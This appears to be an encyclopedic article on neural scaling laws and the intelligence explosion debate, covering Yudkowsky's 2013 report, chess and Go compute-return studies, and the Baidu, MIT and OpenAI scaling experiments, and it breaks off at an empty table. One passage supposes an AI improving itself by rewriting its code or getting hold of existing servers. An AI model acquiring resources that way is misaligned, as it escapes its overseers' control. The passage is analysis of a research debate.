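# Neural scaling laws and the question of how much capability added hardware buys

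## What was asked about hardware in 2013

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to its computing power, data or number of adjustable values. Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the best-known ones between 2017 and 2022, mainly to decide how to spend their training budgets. The formulas also bear on an older question from the debate over machine superintelligence about the return to hardware, which is how much more a thinking system can do when it gets more computing power and its method stays the same.

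The statistician I. J. Good started the debate in 1965 by arguing that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a still better one, he argued, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. Five years later, Yudkowsky reframed the question as a problem in economics in a 93-page technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI described the subject as one of the open problems of its research program in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013).

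In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the returns are on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the output of a thinking system to build a better one. His question combines three others: how much capability a system gains from more computing power with the same algorithms, how much it gains from better algorithms on the same computers, and whether the process dies out or grows explosively when the system puts its gains back into improving itself.

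The answers can differ a good deal, and researchers can study one part separately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a later report, holds the amount of hardware constant and examines whether software progress alone could sustain the loop.

Yudkowsky gave an illustration, not meant as a forecast, in which human researchers double computing speeds every 18 months and then start running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9, the third takes 4.5, and speeds reach infinity after 36 months. The example assumes a return to hardware (a researcher on a computer twice as fast does twice the research in a month), but growth explodes because of the feedback loop, in which each doubling speeds up the next. With a lower return to hardware, the same loop would produce much slower growth.

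### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky described the loop using the multiplication factor k from reactor physics, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions in a pile of uranium. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in December 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

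The pile was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, by the breakdown of fission products. Fission releases the rest at once, and counting only these "prompt" neutrons, k was 0.9946. With a prompt k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon returns arrive as well as how large they are. Yudkowsky presented the pile as a simple process to start from, and said he was not arguing by analogy.

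For AI, k loosely means how much further improvement one unit of improvement leads to. He sketched three cases. In one, k is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Engineers can build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and faster chips add so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories.

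With k slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

His own view was the third case, with prompt k well above 1. He thought a single system could find improvements to reinvest at once, by rewriting its code or getting hold of existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

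### The fizzle argument

The case for k below 1 starts from the premise that, for most interesting tasks, a linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. The usual reason is the size of the search. A program that considers ten options at each step and looks n steps ahead has 10^n sequences to examine, so looking one step further takes ten times the work. Another reason is that the easy discoveries are made first.

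If that premise holds, an AI that invests work w in improving itself gets a return of about log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), the next round gives log(w + log(w + log(w))), and the sequence settles almost immediately. If w is a million units and the logarithms are natural, the first return is about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by about one part in a million, and later rounds change it by far less.

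Readers of the forum post announcing the paper (Yudkowsky, in *New report*) found that the first version of the formula summed repeated logarithms, which eventually turn negative, leaving the next logarithm undefined. A reply there, apparently Yudkowsky's own, restated the idea as a rate, with the system's accumulated work y growing at a speed of log(y). One reader worked out that such a system grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, and never stops growing. Starting from a million units at 13.8 units per step, it needs roughly 70,000 steps to double, by which point its speed has risen to only 14.5. In this version, the fizzle is prolonged growth at nearly the original speed, which still rules out an explosion.

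Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, though he suspected that people who expect nothing interesting to happen do not write papers about it. He offered some evidence for the fizzle himself, from computer chess.

The word "linear" is a harder problem for both sides. One forum reader reasonably objected that he could not see what a linear increase in intelligence would mean. A loudspeaker whose output rises in exact proportion to its power supply also shows linear gains for exponential investment if its output is measured on a logarithmic scale such as decibels. The premise of the fizzle argument has no definite meaning until someone specifies the kind of performance and the scale used to measure it.

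### The reply from brain size

Yudkowsky answered with evidence from human evolution. If linear gains in ability required exponentially more hardware, the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, should have required vastly larger brains. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He wrote that this evolution did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even though brains had to accommodate five million years of improving algorithms.

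He thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly in the algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times as large had been enough to make a human, human evolution would have taken much less time. The factor of four therefore does not measure the return to hardware.

He did draw an argument about energy from brain growth. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's metabolic energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were of little benefit, or if extra neurons added little thinking, selection should favor a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Over hominid history brains grew instead, so, he argued, better algorithms must have raised the value of adding more brain. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting, for example,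 can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

The fossil record shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because it combines two returns, from brain size to ability and from ability to surviving offspring, that nobody can separate from skulls alone. An upper limit is also hard to find. Large heads make childbirth dangerous, which might explain why growth stopped, but Yudkowsky doubted that humans are right at that limit, since some people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains. A forum reader replied that a species at the limit would still show a safety margin, because the harm from losing a mother in childbirth far outweighs the benefit of a little more intelligence. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, though childhood nutrition and other factors complicate the comparison.

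The reply refutes one strong form of the fizzle argument, in which the hardware required grows exponentially regardless of changes in the algorithms. It does not refute the narrower claim that added hardware brings logarithmic returns when the algorithms stay fixed. A fourfold increase in brain size is only two doublings, which would give two modest gains under logarithmic returns, and better algorithms could account for the rest. Brain size and brain design changed together, so the record contains no case of hardware growing while the algorithms stayed fixed.

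### What he said of hardware itself

Yudkowsky wrote that he knew "relatively little" about size as a kind of cognitive investment, but he thought more minds would help least, larger or faster minds would help more, and better-designed minds would help most. Ten poorly linked small processors can do no better than one processor with their combined power, and no number of chimpanzees will match a human's intellectual output. He also thought hardware had usually contributed less to AI than software had.

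He also expected better hardware and better algorithms to multiply each other's value. A $1,000,000 innovation that improves every process by 1% is worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more on a bigger computer. Hardware alone might therefore push a system from k below 1 to k above 1, much as adding uranium bricks makes a pile critical. He imagined an incautious group, excited by early results, running a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw very little way to estimate how likely that was.

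This interaction is also why he thought it pointless to predict the arrival of AI by graphing Moore's Law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do, so there is no fixed amount of hardware at which AI should arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that about a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion operations per second, would equal the human brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

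Hanson put much less weight on design. In a later passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, he argued that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance over 60 years of AI research. If he is right, the capability gained from added hardware should change less from one design to the next, and a measured curve of that relationship should stay useful for longer.

Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky listed questions that matter for policy but on which he did not expect strong data. One was how valuable smarter researchers are to an AI project, "versus a thousand times as much computing power". Company laboratories later produced a good deal of data on the value of more computing power.

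### The research he proposed

He wanted each side of the dispute to write down its growth curves. The first step was to state one person's position as explicit functions from investment to output and list the curves that person thinks history has ruled out. The second was to put several positions into a common format, so that readers could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third, much more ambitious, was to build a broad space of possible curves, give more prior weight to the simple and regular ones, update on the historical record and derive predictions from the curves that still fit. Even then he expected only a few crude yes-or-no answers and no exact rates.

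Yudkowsky wanted the curves to describe causes. Moore's Law plots chip progress against calendar time, but engineers produce that progress, and faster engineers should produce it sooner. He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that an observed regularity can break down when the behavior beneath it changes. For chess, Yudkowsky suggested modeling a program's strength as a function of its computing resources and the time people had spent improving its algorithms. Hanson distrusted this approach and thought people should show that new abstractions work on familiar, well-measured cases before applying them to the far future.

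The paper ends by describing who should do the work. Candidates should know mathematical economics, or at least be able to formulate and solve differential equations. They should have enough experience of statistics or machine learning to know what goes wrong when a model has too many adjustable numbers, and enough cognitive science to guard against their own biases. Yudkowsky thought the project would make a PhD thesis or need a funded team, and he said MIRI would pay only for work likely to yield real answers it did not already have. All of the evidence was to come from history and other known facts. None of the three steps involved an experiment that varied the hardware while holding the method fixed.

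### Training, loss and power laws

The experiments that did this used neural networks, which are programs that turn input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers a network multiplies by are its parameters, and the number of parameters is its size. In training, the network starts with random parameters and makes predictions on batches of examples. After each batch, a procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

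A language model is a neural network that reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run it. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^19 operations. More compute can mean a larger model, more text, or both, whereas a comparison of brain sizes covers only the size of the model.

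Loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions. At each point in a text the model spreads probability over all the tokens that could come next, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come:

loss on one token = −ln(p)

Researchers measure a model's loss in nats. The loss on a token is 1.39 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/4, 0.69 if it gave a probability of 1/2, and zero if it gave a probability of 1. A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on each one. Researchers average the loss over text that they kept out of the training data. Lower is better, but the average cannot fall below a minimum, called the irreducible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty which name a novelist will give to the next character.

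A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. A scaling law for loss often has the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the loss falls. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 0.89. Halving that part takes about a million times the compute.

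The table compares this with the other kinds of return in the dispute. Each row starts at 1, so only how it changes matters.

| Kind of return | Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 4 | Input 8 | Input 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Each doubling of the input adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Each doubling multiplies the output by 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
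| Exponential | Each added unit of input doubles the output | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Falling power law, as for a loss, exponent 0.05 | Each doubling multiplies the output by 0.966 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The logarithmic row is still larger than the rising power law at an input of 16, but by 64 the power law is larger, at 8 compared with 7. The two can be hard to tell apart over a short range, and a power law with a small exponent looks almost exactly like a logarithm until the input has grown enormously.

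Suppose a system reinvests its work, so that its accumulated total grows at a speed set by one of these curves. A logarithmic return gives the fizzle. A rising power law with an exponent below 1 makes growth accelerate but stay slower than any exponential. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and anything steeper, including the exponential return, reaches infinity in finite time, as in the example of researchers running on their own computers. A measured scaling law cannot go straight into this calculation because it gives a loss, and the calculation also requires an estimate of how much research a given drop in loss is worth.

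## Chess, Go and weather forecasting: returns measured in performance

Chess programmers and weather forecasters studied how much added hardware improved performance long before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model. They measured results people wanted, such as games won or more accurate temperature forecasts, so their findings do not depend on converting a drop in loss into a gain in ability. Chess has the longest record, since programs have played in tournaments since the 1960s and the rating system for human players also works for machines.

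### How Elo ratings work

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, on a scale where a fixed gap between two players means a fixed expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If player A has rating r_A and player B has rating r_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The expected score depends only on the gap, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change it.

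Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated that chess programs gain 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about 73 points. By the Elo formula, a program with twice its opponent's computing power would have an expected score of about 60%.

Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that an Elo rating is also the logarithm of another measure, playing strength (γ). Player A's expected score against player B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and a player's rating is 400 × log10(γ). If Elo rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing, γ therefore grows as a power of computing, with an exponent equal to that amount divided by 400. A gain of 242 points gives an exponent of about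 0.6, so doubling the computing multiplies γ by 1.52. The record fits the premise of the fizzle argument only if Elo, rather than γ, is the right scale.

### Chess programs playing themselves

Researchers can hold the method fixed by having a program play a copy of itself that searches less. Ken Thompson did this in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He set each copy to a fixed search depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player). In 1982, copies searching between 3 and 8 plies played 20-game matches against copies searching one ply deeper. The extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average, and the gain did not shrink with depth. In 1983, he and J. H. Condon had copies searching between 4 and 9 plies all play one another, for a total of 300 games, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

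Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one ply deeper takes about six times the speed. At that rate, 246 points per ply is about 95 points per doubling of speed.

Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next 15 years and found gains of roughly 195 to 232 points per ply. The team behind the program Hitech also tested Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. Lotech gained 232 points per ply and Hitech gained 195, which might mean that extra search helps less when a program has more chess knowledge.

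However, none of these numbers is reliable. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, re-analyzed the earlier experiments and found that each match had too few games for statistical significance. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). If one copy scores 15 out of 20, the estimated gap is 191 points, but the 95% range runs from about 40 points to nearly 480. With an error that large, a real decline in returns could easily go unnoticed. Heinz thought at least 1,000 games per match were necessary.

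Heinz then ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He used 2,500 of them to check that the openings were fair to both colors. In the rest, Fritz played copies of itself that searched one ply deeper.

| Depths compared (plies) | Deeper copy's score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 137 |
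| 9 against 8 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 61.9% | 84 |

The decline is statistically significant at the 95% level, though Heinz could not determine its exact size. The deeper copy's wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws increased, while its losses stayed around 11%. This may have as much to do with chess as with computing, because the position limits the best result a player can get, and good opponents leave few chances to win. Practitioners also lowered their estimates as programs improved. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a post on a computer science blog, doubling a program's speed was once thought to add 50 points, but by 2014 the estimate was closer to 30. That lowers the expected score against a half-speed opponent from 57% to 54%.

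### How much of the progress came from hardware

Tournament records cover far more time and hardware than the self-play matches, but programmers were improving their programs throughout. Katja Grace collected such records for game playing (chess and Go), along with data on five other fields, as a visiting fellow at MIRI. MIRI explained in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that it wanted data on what it called intelligence explosion microeconomics.

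Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Her estimates of how much of that gain came from hardware were "very noisy" but consistent with about half. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades (stones are the weaker player's head start), again with about half from hardware. In tests of Go programs, doubling the computing power added about 100 points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels.

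Levy and Newborn found that a gain of 200 rating points per ply of search matched the rise in the best chess programs' ratings between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this match leaves almost no room for gains from better software in those 11 years. Later comparisons show that software did matter. On equal hardware, version 4.1 of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than version 1.1.

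A jump in computer chess ratings in late 2008 shows how hard it is to separate gains from hardware and software. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose just after the association moved some programs to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. A strong new version of Rybka had taken the lead at the same time, and two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped. Grace compared the lists and concluded that the new machines and the new program had each produced a large gain. The average program on the Swedish list rose by 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the extra cores and a switch to 64-bit software, she had only 0 to 30 points left for the doubling of processor speed, compared with the 60 that chess forums usually gave.

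Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record as evidence against an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He plotted Elo ratings against time from the 1980s onward and got nearly a straight line, even though computing capacity had grown exponentially and, he wrote, the algorithms' performance had too. He argued that if designing better machines is like playing chess, intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, as in the fizzle argument. He found that very plausible based on what he knew about computational complexity, but said nobody could know for sure.

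Felten's graph supports the narrower claim that chess ratings rose steadily while two inputs grew exponentially. It plots ratings against time, so it cannot separate the effects of hardware and software. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he reported that some readers saw linear Elo gains as exponential gains in quality, which is how the record looks on the γ scale. Others pointed out that he had left out AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game by playing itself. His argument is weaker when it moves from chess to machine design, because chess has fixed rules and a limit at perfect play, and a chess rating does not measure how well a program could design another program.

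Running an old program on new hardware separates the contributions of hardware and software more directly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of the open-source program Stockfish. An affordable processor was about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013. With eight times the computing, the old version gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling, but it needed 32 times the computing to match the new version. Hardware accounts for 30% to 50% of the total improvement, depending on which of two figures is used for that total.

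The measured software gain also depends on the machine used for the test. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches. The first, on old hardware, measures how little computing the new program needs to beat the old one. The second, on new hardware, measures how much the old program needs to beat the new one. In a made-up example, the new program might need only 1% of the old machine's computing, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's. The software gain would be a factor of 100 by the first test and 10,000 by the second. If programmers write new software to suit bigger computers, some of the gain credited to software would not have happened without the hardware, and no single percentage describes how much of the progress came from each.

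### Weather forecasting and other practical fields

Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors looked for the same pattern outside games. Thompson and colleagues gathered records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line in each:

performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

The slope b is the gain in performance from using ten times as much computing. R² is the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

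| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold computing | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 0.88 |
| Go, since 1990 | Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 0.49 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Average temperature error | 22 | −0.33 °F | 0.94 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Average temperature error | 18 | −0.30 °F | 0.73 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 | 0.87 |
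| Oil exploration (BP) | Successful offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 0.85 |

The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbors. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks produces eight times as many and requires at least eight times as much computation. Forecasters also run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

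If each tenfold increase in computing reduces the forecast error by a third of a degree, cutting the error from 3 °F to 2 °F would take about a thousand times the computing. This trend cannot continue forever. After about nine tenfold increases the error would reach zero, which is impossible because measurements of the atmosphere are imperfect and small differences grow.

The protein and oil results deserve much less weight. The researchers could extract computing figures from only five of around 200 papers from a protein-folding competition. For oil, they had planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's figures looked wrong. They also removed a time trend from BP's record, since companies drill the easiest wells first and success at a given level of computing had been falling by 14 percentage points a year.

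The paper's main finding is that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. These percentages are R² values, which cannot separate the effects of hardware and software when both improve together. Suppose that over each seven-year period chess hardware became ten times as powerful, adding 120 points, and better programs added another 120. A line fitted to that record would have a slope of 240 points per tenfold increase in computing power and an R² near 1, yet hardware would have produced only half the gain. Thompson and colleagues allow for this in their conclusion by crediting computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. Go has the lowest R², and its programs improved sharply after programmers adopted a new search method in 2006.

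They argue that the relationship is causal, citing tests within the fields. NOAA, for example, may run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether doubling the computing would improve the forecast. They add that organizations probably would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not help. Both points are good evidence that hardware matters, but R² still does not measure how much of the improvement came from hardware. The slope for chess is easier to trust, because IBM's Deep Blue team expected about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, and the Stockfish test gives about 210.

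Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents from 0.02 for week-ahead weather to 0.11 for oil, compared with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for ordinary physical capital in national economies. Their figure of 0.05 for chess and Go means little, because it comes from the logarithm of the Elo rating. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the outcome of any game.

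### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Andy Jones avoided the problem of changing programs by training his own. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In AlphaZero, the network suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, a search looks further down the promising lines, and training adjusts the network using the resulting games. Jones varied network size and training length, saved copies of the networks during training, and had these copies play about 700 million games against each other. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly and so set the top of the scale of playing strength.

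He took the best rating on each board at every level of training compute. The resulting curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and goes flat again at perfect play. The slope was the same on every board, but each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed to rise above random play by 4 and the compute needed for perfect play by 7. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes roughly 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Curves fitted on the small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

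Jones summarized the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The Elo formula gives 70% for 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and exactly two thirds for 400. The same odds arise in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones wondered whether a Hex player might have a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to its compute, but he said the match could be a coincidence.

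He also measured how far training compute can replace compute used during play. With ten times the training compute, a network could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move. A network that needed to examine 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times the training. He suggested that search during play takes less compute because it only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

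Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. Playing strength γ grew as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, so the best network for ten times the compute was about four times as large. The gains stopped near perfect play, as they had in Hex.

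The table converts the estimates to a common unit, the value of one doubling.

| Estimate | Computing doubled | Elo gain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle at chess, 1982 | During play | 95 | 63% |
| Stockfish 2013 version at chess | During play | 63 | 59% |
| Go programs in Grace | During play | about 100 | 64% |
| Hex in Jones | In training | 151 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago in Neumann and Gros | In training | 66 | 59% |

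The two AlphaZero experiments used the same basic method and varied the same kind of compute, but the gain in Hex was more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros did not know why, but suggested that the type of game or the shape of the networks might explain it, since Jones had increased both depth and width while they had kept depth constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes both results as cases of one pattern, in which Elo rises with the logarithm of training compute. The pattern may hold for many games, but researchers have to measure its slope separately for each one. If the slope changes this much between board games, none of these numbers can be used to estimate general ability.

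Neumann and Gros also checked whether prediction error, or loss, could be used as a measure of playing strength. They measured each network's loss on positions that a program had solved, and compared it with how well the network played. The loss was a poor predictor of how strength grew with scale, both for the part of the network that picks moves and for the part that judges who is winning.

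## Training experiments at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Researchers evaluated language models by their prediction error, because the models have no opponent to beat and could not be rated like chess programs. They did the same for networks that translate text or recognize images and speech. Theorists had studied such errors since the late 1980s using learning curves, which relate a model's error on new examples to the number of training examples rather than to the hardware used.

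In 1992 and 1993, Shun-ichi Amari and his co-workers used methods from statistical physics to show that the error should follow a power law

error = a × D^(−α)

where D is the number of training examples and α is 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the assumptions. Coin tossing shows how an exponent of 0.5 can arise. Someone who estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from D tosses will typically be off by an amount proportional to 1/√D, so four times as many tosses halve the error.

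In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on portions of a billion-word collection of text. Hestness, Narang and colleagues wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that the average error in that experiment appeared to follow a power law. Another team concluded in 2017 that the accuracy of image classifiers instead rises with the logarithm of the amount of data.

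### Baidu and the slope of the learning curve

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, tested translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field they took a leading network design and a large training set, shuffled the set and split it into shards. Each shard was about twice the size of the one before, and together they spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size. For each shard, the team searched for the model size and training settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments took the equivalent of one graphics processor (GPU) running for about 50 years.

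The Baidu researchers adjusted the model's size for each subset of the training data because a network of fixed size runs out of capacity as the data grows. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The best results from all the subsets show steady improvement over a wider range of data than a single network size does.

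| Field | Measure of error | Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
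| Image classification | Loss | 0.350 | 7 times |
| Theory, for comparison | | 0.5 | 4 times |

The figures in the last column hold only if the power law continues that far. Every measured exponent is smaller than theory predicted, and the exponent for language is the smallest. Hestness and colleagues knew of no theory that explained the values.

The exponent also depends on how researchers score the network. It is 0.309 for an image classifier with one guess per image, but 0.488, close to the theoretical 0.5, when the classifier gets five guesses and is counted wrong only if all five are wrong. Chess programs likewise improve at different rates on the Elo and γ scales.

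Changing a network's design moved the curve up or down without making it steeper. The team tested three networks on word prediction. Two were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, and the third had a rather different design. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one, but both improved equally with more data, and the third network's curve had almost the same slope. A different training procedure lowered the loss of the character models by about 5% but barely changed the exponent.

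If better designs generally lower the loss without changing the exponent, each improvement is equivalent to multiplying the training data by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.094, a design that lowers the loss by 5% does as much as training on about 1.7 times as much text, whether the training set is small or large. It would also help forecasters, as Hanson's view of architecture suggests, because a slope measured on one design would apply to the next. The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of designs from one period.

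On the largest shards of training data, the error tended to drift above the power law. For the language models, Hestness and colleagues responded by tuning the training settings more thoroughly, which usually closed much of the gap. A low error on held-out examples is a real result even after heavy tuning, but if researchers mostly tune the points that miss the line, the line can look straighter than it would if they tuned every point equally thoroughly.

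Hestness and colleagues expected each faster generation of chips to bring a predictable gain in accuracy. But their experiments varied the amount of data, so the gain from hardware has to be calculated. The size of their best word-predicting models grew as data to the power 0.69. If each model makes the same number of passes through its data, compute grows with model size times data, or as data to the power 1.69. Dividing the loss exponent for data, 0.066, by 1.69 gives an exponent of 0.039 for compute, so ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 9%. This figure is rough, since the number of passes may well have varied.

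### MIT and the joint effect of data and model size

The Baidu method was expensive because it required a search for the best model at every scale, including the largest. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, raised this objection and tried to predict the errors of large networks from small ones. The team, based mainly at MIT, chose a rule for enlarging each network, usually by widening its layers, and kept all the other settings fixed. On six image datasets and three text datasets, they trained networks at many combinations of model size and data. One formula described the results well:

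error = a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c

D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large D and N become. The researchers added a correction for very small models and datasets, where the error levels off at what random guessing would give.

The formula shows why increasing only one input eventually stops helping. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the first two terms are 0.1 each. Making the model 1,000 times larger reduces the second term to about 0.013 but leaves the first at 0.1, so the removable error falls from 0.2 to about 0.113. Without more data, no increase in model size can bring it below 0.1.

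Rosenfeld and colleagues then tested the formula on networks they had left out of the fit. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, they fitted it to networks with at most one-sixteenth of the largest network's parameters and one-eighth of the data. Its predictions for larger combinations of network and dataset were off by 4.5% on average. For a collection of Wikipedia text, the average error was 0.5%. The largest combination needed about 128 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, so the formula was predicting results well outside the range it was fitted to, although the networks had at most about 45 million parameters.

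They also worked out how to reach a given error with the least compute. Training compute is proportional to N × D, and it is lowest for a given error when α × a × D^(−α) equals β × b × N^(−β). If researchers keep that balance as compute grows, the removable error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With α and β both at 0.3, the exponent for compute is 0.15. Error falls more slowly with compute than with data or model size alone because the added compute has to be split between the two.

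Rosenfeld and colleagues tested only fixed training settings. They suspected the same kind of formula would hold if researchers adjusted the settings according to a rule as networks grew, but left testing this for later work.

### OpenAI and the three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained much larger networks at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and measured how loss changes with compute. Most of the networks were Transformers, which can directly use all the earlier tokens in a passage when predicting the next one. The training text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had a minimum score. Model sizes ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

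The results fitted three formulas:

| Input in short supply | Loss in nats | Effect of doubling the input | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
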